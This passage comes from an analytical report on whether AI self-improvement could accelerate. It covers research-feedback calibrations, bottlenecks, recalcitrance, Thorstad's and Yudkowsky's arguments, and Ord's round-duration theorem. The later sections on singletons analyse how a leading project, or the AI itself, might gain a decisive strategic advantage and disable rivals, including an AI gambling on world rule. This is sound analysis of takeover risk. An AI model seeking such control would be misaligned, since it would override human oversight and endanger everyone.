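They set the return to research at 1, the value derived in the last section from a yearly tripling of both efficiency and effort. For the last factor, they use the rise of about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, and assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal increase in compute. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 points. (They define capability as the exponential of ECI, which makes the elasticity 6.5, but the choice of scale cancels out when the factors are multiplied.) For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to produce 1% more research effort, so one whole point has to produce about 15% more.

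Nobody has measured how much research effort each point adds. One rough estimate starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or 8.7% with continuous compounding, which is the rate the model needs.

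At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 2.3%. The loop speeds up progress but cannot sustain it without growing staff and compute.

### How much the inputs could change the answer

Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine authors, call this calibration "very loose". The table shows how the loop's strength changes when we vary one input at a time, and then two together.

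| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain estimated per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 15% | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| Research effort doubled each year | 10% | 8.7% | 0.89 |
| Research effort quadrupled each year | 19% | 8.7% | 0.45 |
| AI made staff 2 times as productive, not 4 | 15% | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| Staff supply only a third of research effort | 15% | 2.9% | 0.19 |
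| Staff were only 1.5 times as productive after the first 8 points | 15% | 12% over the last 8 | 0.80 |
| The same, and research effort doubled each year | 10% | 12% over the last 8 | 1.26 |

No single change in the table brings the loop to 1, but two together do. The figure of 6.5 matters less than it seems to, because if capability responded less to compute, better methods would have to explain more of the past progress. The return to research would then be higher, and the two errors would roughly cancel. The result depends mainly on how many points a year better methods have added. The model implies about 7, and Ho and colleagues' separate estimate of 0.3 units a year gives the same number.

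The fourfold gain is the weakest input, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's (2026) own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR explains that answers about speed are likely to be too high because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. The poll answers are also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

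The effect of capability on research effort can also be estimated without polls. Cunningham and colleagues show that it equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers, multiplied by the percentage increase in workers that one ECI point is worth. An older Epoch study implies that a point is worth between 15% and 30% more workers, so AI workers would have to take up between half and all of research spending before the loop closed. Labs do not publish this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything from tiny to very large.

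Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. More recent polls do not clearly show this. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews for METR, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times. That is three times the March figure, but if Anthropic's models gained points at 1.9 times Epoch's usual rate, they also added about 15 points between March and October. Tripling over 15 points is a gain of about 7% a point, slightly less than before. The two polls asked different people in different ways, so this comparison is only rough.

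### What a doubling would mean

A loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still speed up progress a lot. If staff and compute keep growing as before, a loop of strength *L* eventually makes methods improve 1/(1 − *L*) times as fast as they would without it. For the original estimate of 0.56, this is 2.3 times. A doubling of the rate of progress is therefore compatible with a loop strength well below 1.

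METR's larger figure, 1.9, is harder to explain this way. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods supply a little over half of the yearly gain in capability and compute supplies the rest. If the growth of compute has not changed, methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. A loop of 0.56 would never reach 2.7, and would take several years to get near 2.3. METR's alternative figure of 1.4 requires methods to improve only about 1.7 times as fast, which such a loop could produce. Whether METR's findings contradict the calibration, which came out seven weeks earlier, therefore depends largely on which developers' models the index includes.

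Other loops could contribute. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips. They also find cheaper ways to run models, so the same chips support more AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add to that of the main one, so the other loops together would need to supply the missing 0.44. They expect the revenue loop to be slower, and they think the running-cost loop is weak at present because agents in METR's NanoGPT test gained less and less from additional spending.

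### Experiments, judgment and data

The calibration treats the effect of capability on research as a fixed number. That effect would shrink if some other part of research failed to keep up. If AI made 80% of a project's work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the project would finish only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into an example, because Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. It also says its staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company has capacity to pursue.

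The bottleneck that economists discuss most is compute for experiments. In 2025 the researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that labs were already short of compute, so they were unlikely to give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of it. He did not expect an obvious acceleration in AI progress.

Lambert also doubted that AI could do the important part of the research. He wrote that agents are good at improving a narrow score by trial and error, but that researchers made their largest gains by studying data closely and acting on hunches. He gives an example of a gain that no score would have led an agent to find. In his own work on a model called Tülu 3, a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics and reasoning.

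One reader replied that Lambert had misjudged *AI 2027*, the forecast he was criticising. Its large multipliers come from systems that match the best human researchers at the whole job, including work with messy data. For systems that only automate coding, the forecast assumes a speedup of about 5 times, and the reader expected about 3. Both figures are above METR's later estimate of 2, but METR measured how fast benchmark scores rose rather than research speed.

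The best evidence on judgment comes from comparing research that can be scored with research that can't. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by the share of a known performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

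Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) describes two case studies with no such score. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given research questions from unpublished conference papers. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. This is a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. But the agents failed where Lambert expected them to, at choosing what was worth doing and showing it convincingly. METR's November finding is similar. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers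 described early signs that it soon might.

Data may be less of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most progress in methods is really progress in data. Filtering pre-training text looks like a one-time gain. For later training stages, labs build practice tasks with checkable answers, which AI could help design.

ETV Bharat also reports that METR found no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck in methods, training compute, experiments or data in the next 12 months. METR added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks. METR's finding is stronger evidence than Lambert's argument because METR saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

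### How a spurt stalls

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a burst of progress that looks self-sustaining and then ends. Suppose that training depends on two processes, that the total compute needed is the sum of what each needs, and that AI keeps improving one process but cannot improve the other.

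| Improvement in the process AI works on | Overall gain if it was half the cost | Overall gain if it was 90% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times |

When one process accounts for 90% of the cost, making it twice as efficient early on nearly doubles overall efficiency. Later, improving the same process tenfold, from 10 to 100 times its original efficiency, less than doubles overall efficiency. A process can also have a low limit of its own. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can't make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI seems to be speeding up training as a whole, but the results don't show how close the limit is.

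They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least where they are hard to check, such as choosing a new architecture whose benefits may show only at full scale. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup is an easily checked result. As in the apple-picking model, a stall may last only until the next AI model can work on the bottleneck.

The loop could also accelerate without AI becoming much better at other things, such as running a business or planning over years, because it needs only the skills that improve training methods. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A planner that depends on feedback from the outside world would benefit from it only indirectly.

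### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by how many people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies this idea to AI research. His reproduction number is

closure × gain / hardening

Gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Closure is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. Hardening is how much productivity falls because the easier improvements have already been made, so it corresponds to rising recalcitrance. If the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation to the next.

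Like Cunningham and colleagues, Burtsev puts the threshold at 1, but he separates what AI could contribute (gain) from what a lab manages to use (closure). If gain is 3 and hardening is 2, the reproduction number is 0.75 with a closure of 0.5 and 1.35 with a closure of 0.9. A lab could therefore cross the threshold by clearing its review backlog, without improving its models. In his basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. So a lab can progress quickly while below the threshold, or be slightly above it and show nothing unusual for some time.

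Burtsev assumes that any set of research methods has a limit, and that progress gets steadily harder as a system approaches it. Closure also rises as AI becomes more capable, so the reproduction number first climbs and then falls. With a gain of 3, it is above 1 only between about 10% and 30% of the way to the limit. The table shows his simulations, with the peak reproduction number calculated from his formula. He places AGI (human-level AI) at 50% of the way to the limit and ASI (superintelligence) at 80%.

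| Gain | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates should be given no weight as forecasts. Burtsev fitted the 24 years to a survey of experts and chose most of the other values for illustration, because nobody has measured gain, closure or hardening. The pattern is more useful. In the model, feedback far below the threshold still brings superintelligence 22 years closer, and a loop that barely crosses 1 for a short time cuts the gap between AGI and ASI to a sixth of its length. There is no sudden change at the threshold. A new kind of architecture could also raise the limit and start another period of growth.

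Burtsev's model also covers several labs that learn from one another. Suppose each of two labs has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and an improvement at one also produces 0.4 of an improvement at the other. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so their combined progress amplifies itself, though neither lab's would alone. In his open-exchange scenario, three labs that are each below the threshold of 1 go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive labs, even though the open labs put in 20% less effort.

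Anthropic's redactions could limit this kind of exchange. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what was driving the company's speedup would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If the redactions work, they weaken the industry-wide loop and leave more of the gain with Anthropic.

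## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets the seven cases side by side. Effort here means research time, computing or both.

| Case | What improved | Did each gain take more effort? | Did progress slow? | Known ceiling | Does a gain speed up the next one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor (theory only) | Accuracy of predictions | Yes, near the limits | Yes, in percentage terms | Perfect calculation from the available data | Yes, by assumption |
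| Forecasting | Weather: days of useful forecast. World events: accuracy | Weather: yes, about 100 times the computing per extra day. Events: unknown | No | Weather: about two weeks, disputed. Events: level unknown | Hardly |
| Chess | Playing strength | Yes, per Elo point | Yes, since about 2021 | Perfect play | Only within the game |
| Computer chips | Transistor density | Per doubling, yes. Per transistor, no | Only after about 2014 | About 11 more doublings on a flat chip | Yes, after years |
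| NanoGPT speedrun | Training time | Per 1%, yes at first, then roughly constant | Yes, until a new method arrived | None known | Hardly, because ideas were the constraint |
| Frontier language models | Score on a capability index | Yes, two or three times as much per point each year | No | A floor for loss, none known for capability | Yes, after months |
| AI research done by AI | Speed of AI research | Unknown | No, and it may have doubled | None known | Yes, but probably too weakly to sustain itself |

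### Rising difficulty and steady progress

Wherever researchers have measured the effort behind each gain, that effort rose for at least part of the period measured. Weather forecasts and language models still kept improving, as did chips for four decades, because people added computing power and researchers fast enough to compensate. Whether progress slows therefore depends on how fast effort grows as well as how fast difficulty rises. In a self-improving system, the growth in effort depends on how much research each gain makes possible.

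The cases differ in how close they are to a ceiling. Progress in chess slowed as engines approached perfect play. Operational weather forecasts could still gain several days of range before reaching the usually cited limit. Nobody knows of a ceiling near today's language models, though that may only be because nobody knows how to calculate one.

New methods also made progress easier again in several cases. Machine-learned weather models improved forecasts as much as years of growth in computing would have, and one new idea made the speedrun about six times as fast. In chess, neural networks sped up progress for a while, but then further gains became harder again. A measured rise in difficulty therefore applies to one method and can overstate how hard progress will be with the next. It's unclear whether AI can find such methods by itself. Prime Intellect's agents made no gains on the speedrun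 when every idea had to be new.

Gains in chips take years to feed into further gains, and gains in language models take months. This feedback barely exists in weather forecasting and chess, which have the cleanest records. The data are worst for AI research, where the feedback is strongest, so any general claim about recalcitrance has to extend the evidence from one kind of case to the other.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

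Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a general claim of this kind. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt:

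- good ideas become harder to find;
- a single bottleneck can slow the whole process;
- growth runs into physical limits and shortages of resources;
- intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it.

Thorstad cites medicine and farming, as well as chips, as fields where research productivity has fallen. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

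Whether Thorstad is right depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the work each improvement takes. Over ten doublings of chip density, the work needed for each doubling rose about fourfold. Researchers who ran on those chips would have become about a thousand times as fast, if speed had kept up with density. For language models, the lowest estimate of the return to research is 0.4. At that return, each doubling takes almost six times as much work as the last, so the work outgrows the researchers and Thorstad is right. At the highest estimate, 3.3, he is wrong. The drug figures don't help choose between these estimates, because better drugs can't be used to do research.

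His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. By Amdahl's law, making nine-tenths of a process instantaneous speeds it up only tenfold. Chip manufacturing and human code review are bottlenecks of this kind. But a tenfold limit is still well above the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, and AI may later speed up the remaining tenth.

Physical limits determine where growth must end. Thorstad quotes two advocates of an intelligence explosion whose minimum target is intelligence two or three orders of magnitude above the human level, or 7 to 10 doublings. A flat chip has room for about 11 more doublings of density, so this limit would not clearly prevent an explosion of that size, though progress would slow well before the last doubling.

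Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence need not grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he thinks few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good reason not to measure intelligence by computing power. It matters less for a system that can already do a researcher's job, because greater efficiency allows more copies of it to run, even if none is cleverer. The Forethought paper calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since such a system could also work on improving its own intelligence.

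In the working-paper version of the same article, Thorstad (2022) also criticises Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that constant effort had doubled the capacity of machines every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Thorstad replies that effort grew 18-fold and that capacity is not intelligence. Only the second objection greatly weakens Bostrom's argument. Even with the 18-fold growth, the effort needed for each added transistor fell roughly as density to the power −0.8, compared with −1 under constant effort. If density were intelligence, either exponent would produce a blow-up.

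Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't met their burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible. A return to research that stayed well above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, through a hundredfold gain in efficiency, would do much to meet that burden, but nobody has measured one so far.

### The hard intelligence hypothesis

Some writers on AI takeoff hold a simpler view, the hard intelligence hypothesis, that intelligence grows less than proportionally to the resources used to raise it, including intelligence itself. They expect each generation of self-improving AI to take longer than the last and bring a smaller gain.

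Their prediction does not follow from the hypothesis alone. Suppose intelligence grows as total research work raised to a power *a*, and the system works at a rate proportional to its intelligence. Then *a* is the return to research, and the hypothesis says it is below 1. Solving the equation gives three outcomes:

| Return to research | Gain in intelligence each year | Percentage growth each year |
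|---|---|---|
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Rises | Falls |
| 0.5 | Stays the same | Falls |
| Below 0.5 | Falls | Falls |

The gains shrink only if the return is below 0.5. If the return is 0.9 and the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes about 14 years, which many people would call a takeoff. If the return is 0.5, the same improvement takes about 1,000 years.

Yudkowsky describes a more extreme position, which he calls the intelligence fizzle and does not hold. On this view, equal gains on most problems take exponentially more computing, so an AI that puts *w* units of work into itself gets back only log(*w*). If it reinvests that, it reaches log(*w* + log(*w*)). An AI that starts with 1,000 units gets 6.908 at first and 6.915 after reinvesting, so the process stops almost at once.

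But this calculation assumes that the system reinvests its intelligence only once, as a small addition to its work. A system that did log(*w*) units of new work every day would keep improving, though more and more slowly. It would gain its next whole unit after about 230 days and the one after that in about 550 more, so an explosion would still be unlikely.

Weather forecasting, where each extra day multiplied the computing needed, looks like the fizzle scenario. Chips contradict even the mild version of the hypothesis, if progress is measured by density. For language models, most estimates of the return lie above 0.5 and several lie above 1. The hypothesis also needs a scale on which equal steps mark equal gains in intelligence, and as the chess ratings showed, nobody has one. It would gain strong support if companies stopped adding staff and chips, which they are unlikely to do deliberately,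 and the time between equally large improvements then grew longer.

### What human evolution suggests

In 2013, eleven years before Thorstad's article, Yudkowsky argued from the history of the human brain that intelligence is not very hard to improve. Natural selection has no foresight and did not become a better designer as brains improved. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed sharply. By his figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. He thinks brain sizes, tools and signs of language advanced at a steady or somewhat increasing rate.

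Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' but have much the same anatomy. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argues that evolution must have found these through modest changes, since only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. He also argues that if returns had diminished steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Instead, humans dominate through intelligence in a way that none of the millions of poisonous species does through poison.

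Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence almost certainly grew stronger once hominids competed mainly with their brains, so each improvement may have taken far more selection than before. But he argues that genetics limits how far the returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises its bearers' fitness by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading through the species, and takes about 875 generations to do so in a population of 500,000. If the advantage is 0.3%, the chance is 0.6% and the time is 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen that far, evolution would nearly have stopped.

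This limit applies to fitness rather than intelligence, so it constrains intelligence less than it seems to. If brains came to matter more for survival and mating, a mutation that raised intelligence slightly could raise fitness a lot, and it would spread anyway. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection, where everyone competes for whoever seems slightly smarter, but it could apply to any contest that people win by being a little cleverer than others.

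He considers two other problems with the evidence. Some of the human advantage may have come from gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, a step that no later improvement can repeat. And we could only have observed a planet on which intelligence did evolve, so we can infer little from its appearance here about how hard it was to reach.

Even if Yudkowsky reads the fossils correctly, steady selection pressure producing steady gains implies only constant absolute recalcitrance. In Bostrom's equation, that gives exponential growth once the system does its own improving, and a blow-up only if effort rises faster than intelligence. Yudkowsky expects faster growth because engineers can plan. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, since half a wheel is useless, while an engineer can imagine the whole design. He infers that, at every level,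 improving intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. But it can be easier for engineers at every level and still get harder as intelligence rises. Genetic evidence that selection on brains grew much faster than the brains improved would count heavily against his view.

The fossil record is also short. A fourfold increase in brain size is only two doublings, and an explosion would need many more.

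### How long each round takes

Ord shows why a short record is a serious problem. In the Forethought paper, he treats self-improvement as a series of rounds, each with a duration and a gain. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite time;
- the gains add up to infinity.

If one condition fails, meeting the other does not make up for it. The table compares two systems that start with a capability of 1. In the first, each round takes a year and adds the square of the current capability. In the second, each round adds one unit but takes half as long as the round before.

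| Rounds completed | Fixed rounds: years elapsed | Capability | Shrinking rounds: years elapsed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,806 | 1.875 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.3 million | 1.94 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 trillion | 1.97 | 7 |

The system with fixed rounds never reaches infinite capability, although it would after exactly one year if the same rule worked continuously. The system with shrinking rounds reaches infinity after two years. But its twentieth round lasts about a minute and leaves it with a capability of only 21, so in practice the rounds would hit a minimum length long before its capability became very large. The system with fixed rounds would be far more dangerous. Ord's theorem can be used to determine which systems reach infinity, but not which ones become powerful soon.

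For a blow-up, the rounds also have to shrink fast enough. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit and no blow-up occurs. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and the system reaches infinity by then. After a thousand rounds, the first system has been running for 7.5 years and the second for 7.25, and their latest rounds differ in length by 7%, so an observer with noisy data could hardly tell them apart.

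The same difficulty affects the usual measure of returns, the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to capability. In the economists' model, this elasticity is above 1 whenever the return to research is above 1, and growth then leads to a blow-up, meaning infinite capability in finite time, if nothing changes. But a measurement covers only the range of capability that a system has already passed through. An elasticity of 1.4 today could fall to 0.9 after the next thousandfold gain, and an elasticity of 0.9 could rise. Ord concludes that a value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is some evidence against one, but that neither is conclusive. A rising growth rate doesn't prove that a blow-up is coming either. If capability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and this pattern continued, capability would grow about 300-fold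 in a year without ever reaching infinity.

A curve can fit a long record well and still fail to predict a later change, as happened with world population. In 1960, von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth sped up for a while and then slowed, and Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

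Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study how soon anyone could detect acceleration. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and more often as capability grows. For illustration they use a published estimate of about 1.39 for the return to research. If each improvement adds 5%, their formula implies that an observer would need roughly 45 improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth at a 5% error rate, and capability would have grown about ninefold by then. This assumes the observer sees every improvement and knows the starting rate exactly. Real observers see much less, so they would need longer.

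The estimate needs caution because it includes a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. More likely, some of the output attributed to researchers came from something that grew along with them, such as computing.

Li and colleagues also confirm that any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research prevents a blow-up in their models. Growth can still be extremely fast. With their value for the return and a six-month delay, the total number of doublings eventually rises by about 39% every six months.

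How long a round of improvement takes depends on what AI is improving. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, improving pre-training takes months, and rewriting the software around a model takes seconds. The shortest rounds are the least promising, because improvements to the software around an unchanged model soon run out. He expects every useful kind of round to have a minimum length. Progress would then speed up while the rounds got shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as the system approached a ceiling. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

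Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report how long their rounds take, especially for pre-training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Durations are much easier to measure than intelligence and need no agreed scale.

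## What each answer implies for a singleton

Bostrom argues that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project will win control of the world. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which summarises Bostrom's chapter, one project must start ahead of the others. Its lead in capability must then grow until rivals can no longer resist it, giving it a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, the people who control the project, or the AI itself, must use that advantage to form a singleton.

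Bostrom finds the starting lead plausible because in several past races to develop a strategic technology, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. He also thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage. One reader in Grace's group illustrated this with the American atomic monopoly of 1945. If an attack had offered a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, the United States would probably have declined, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might have accepted.

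Recalcitrance matters most to the step in between, where the lead has to grow.

### What happens to a six-month lead

Suppose two projects improve according to the same rule,

dI/dt = I^p

with time in years and a starting intelligence of 1, and one begins six months after the other. The exponent *p* measures how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. In the economists' model, with λ equal to 1, *p* is 2 − 1/*r*, so a lower return to research means a lower *p*.

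If *p* is 0, both projects gain one unit a year, and the leader is at 10.5 when the follower is at 10. If *p* is 1, both grow exponentially and the leader stays 1.65 times ahead. If *p* is 2, the leader reaches 10 after 0.9 years, when the follower has been running for 0.4 years and is at 1.67. The leader's intelligence becomes infinite after one year, when the follower is at 2.

| Return to research, r | Exponent, p | Follower's level when the leader reaches 10 | Follower's level when the leader reaches 100 |
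|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.1 | 61 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| No rise in difficulty | 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

When the follower starts, the leader is at 1.5 to 2 in every row, so the early gap is a poor predictor of what will happen later.

A minimum doubling time would rule out the infinity in the last row. If the minimum is a month, a six-month lead eventually amounts to six doublings, or a factor of 64. That is still a very large lead, and Ord warns in his Forethought paper that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. But if both projects hit the same ceiling, the follower reaches it six months after the leader and the gap disappears.

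### Ratio, gap or time

In every row of the table, the follower reaches each level six months after the leader, so whether the leader has become more powerful depends on which kind of lead we care about. The absolute gap is the least useful measure because it depends on an arbitrary scale. The ratio matters when the projects compete for shares of something, such as markets or research output, while the lead in time matters when the leader needs months to turn its capability into control.

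Suppose a project needs a level of 100 to disable its rivals, and a rival needs a level of 10 to protect itself. The leader can disable the follower only if it reaches 100 before the follower reaches 10. The time it has to do so is its six-month lead minus the time it takes to climb from 10 to 100.

| Return to research, r | Time to climb from 10 to 100 | Leader's window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 years | None |
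| 1 | 2.3 years | None |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 25 days |
| No rise in difficulty | 1.1 months | 4.9 months |

A project's window to act can't be longer than its original lead, however fast its growth. If it needs a year to build enough drones or factories, it can't finish within a six-month lead unless it slows its rival down.

The result also depends on how much easier defence is than attack. If the rival needs a level of 70 instead of 10 to protect itself, a leader with an *r* of only 1 has a window of about seven weeks. Nobody knows the real levels, and they probably differ between hacking, persuasion and conventional war.

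Rivals also need time to decide what to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Governments that still work at human speed might fail to respond even if they had the means. The same limit applies to the leader's own staff, unless they leave the decisions to their AI.

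### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project might not need a fast takeoff to gain such an advantage. He considered a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for one power to dominate others during the Industrial Revolution, though not for much of earlier history. He inferred that the lead a project needs shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, so 30 years would become between three years and about four months. Leads of that length are fairly common today.

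He later withdrew the argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in distance as they accelerate, but stay three seconds apart in time. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks.

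A lead measured in time shrinks as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces a large share of that progress. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 50 that nobody else knows, which is a six-month lead. If AI speeds the field up to 1,000 ideas a year, nearly all of them public, those 50 ideas give a lead of only 18 days, and the leader would need 500 secret ideas to stay six months ahead. Kokotajlo guesses that a company with about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share, but he gives no calculation for this figure.

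The two tables above assume that each project uses only its own discoveries, so they fit secretive projects better than an industry whose researchers publish, change jobs and study one another's products.

### Copying and compute

Copying can erase a lead that would otherwise grow under the equation. If the follower starts six months behind and needs only a third as long to copy each advance as the leader took to discover it, it catches up three months after it starts. This holds for every value of *p*, because copying shortens every step in the same proportion. If copying takes three-quarters as long as discovery, the follower needs a year and a half to catch up. If difficulty doesn't rise, the leader's intelligence becomes infinite in the equation long before then.

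Rising recalcitrance probably helps followers. As good ideas become harder to find, the leader spends longer searching for each one, but each may take no longer to copy. In the NanoGPT speedrun, borrowed ideas took far fewer resources than original ones, but they were already public. A secretive lab's rivals would first have to find out what to copy.

Rivals may not need to learn much about a leader's advance to reproduce it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that performance rose as the model did more computing per answer, and Forethought says the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon built its own reasoning model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers can also train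 their own models on the output of any model they can buy access to.

Bostrom thinks a rival could need months to change its approach even if it had closely monitored the leader's project. One of Grace's readers doubted this, since a government that had stolen the leader's code could just run it. Another replied that the code might not suit the rival's hardware, and that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost. A rival that stole a trained model would need only enough chips to run it, so the delay would probably be shorter than if it had stolen a training method.

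More compute gives a project a lasting advantage. Suppose one project has twice as much compute as its rival and so improves twice as fast at any given level of capability. If *r* is 0.5, it eventually becomes twice as capable as the rival. If *r* is 0.67, it becomes four times as capable, and if *r* is 1 or more, its advantage grows without limit. But a six-month head start makes almost no difference in the end if *r* is below 1. So when intelligence is hard to improve, having the most compute matters more than starting first.

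### How long leads last now

Publicly known leads in AI have been short. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

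The seven-week figure understates how long a company leads, because companies often break their own records. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 that December. No other company appears until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, so OpenAI led in reasoning models for more than six months.

The gaps between groups of developers are longer. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four months on average between January and May 2026. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier over that period was American. These figures suggest that a country is more likely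 than a company to hold a lead long enough to use it.

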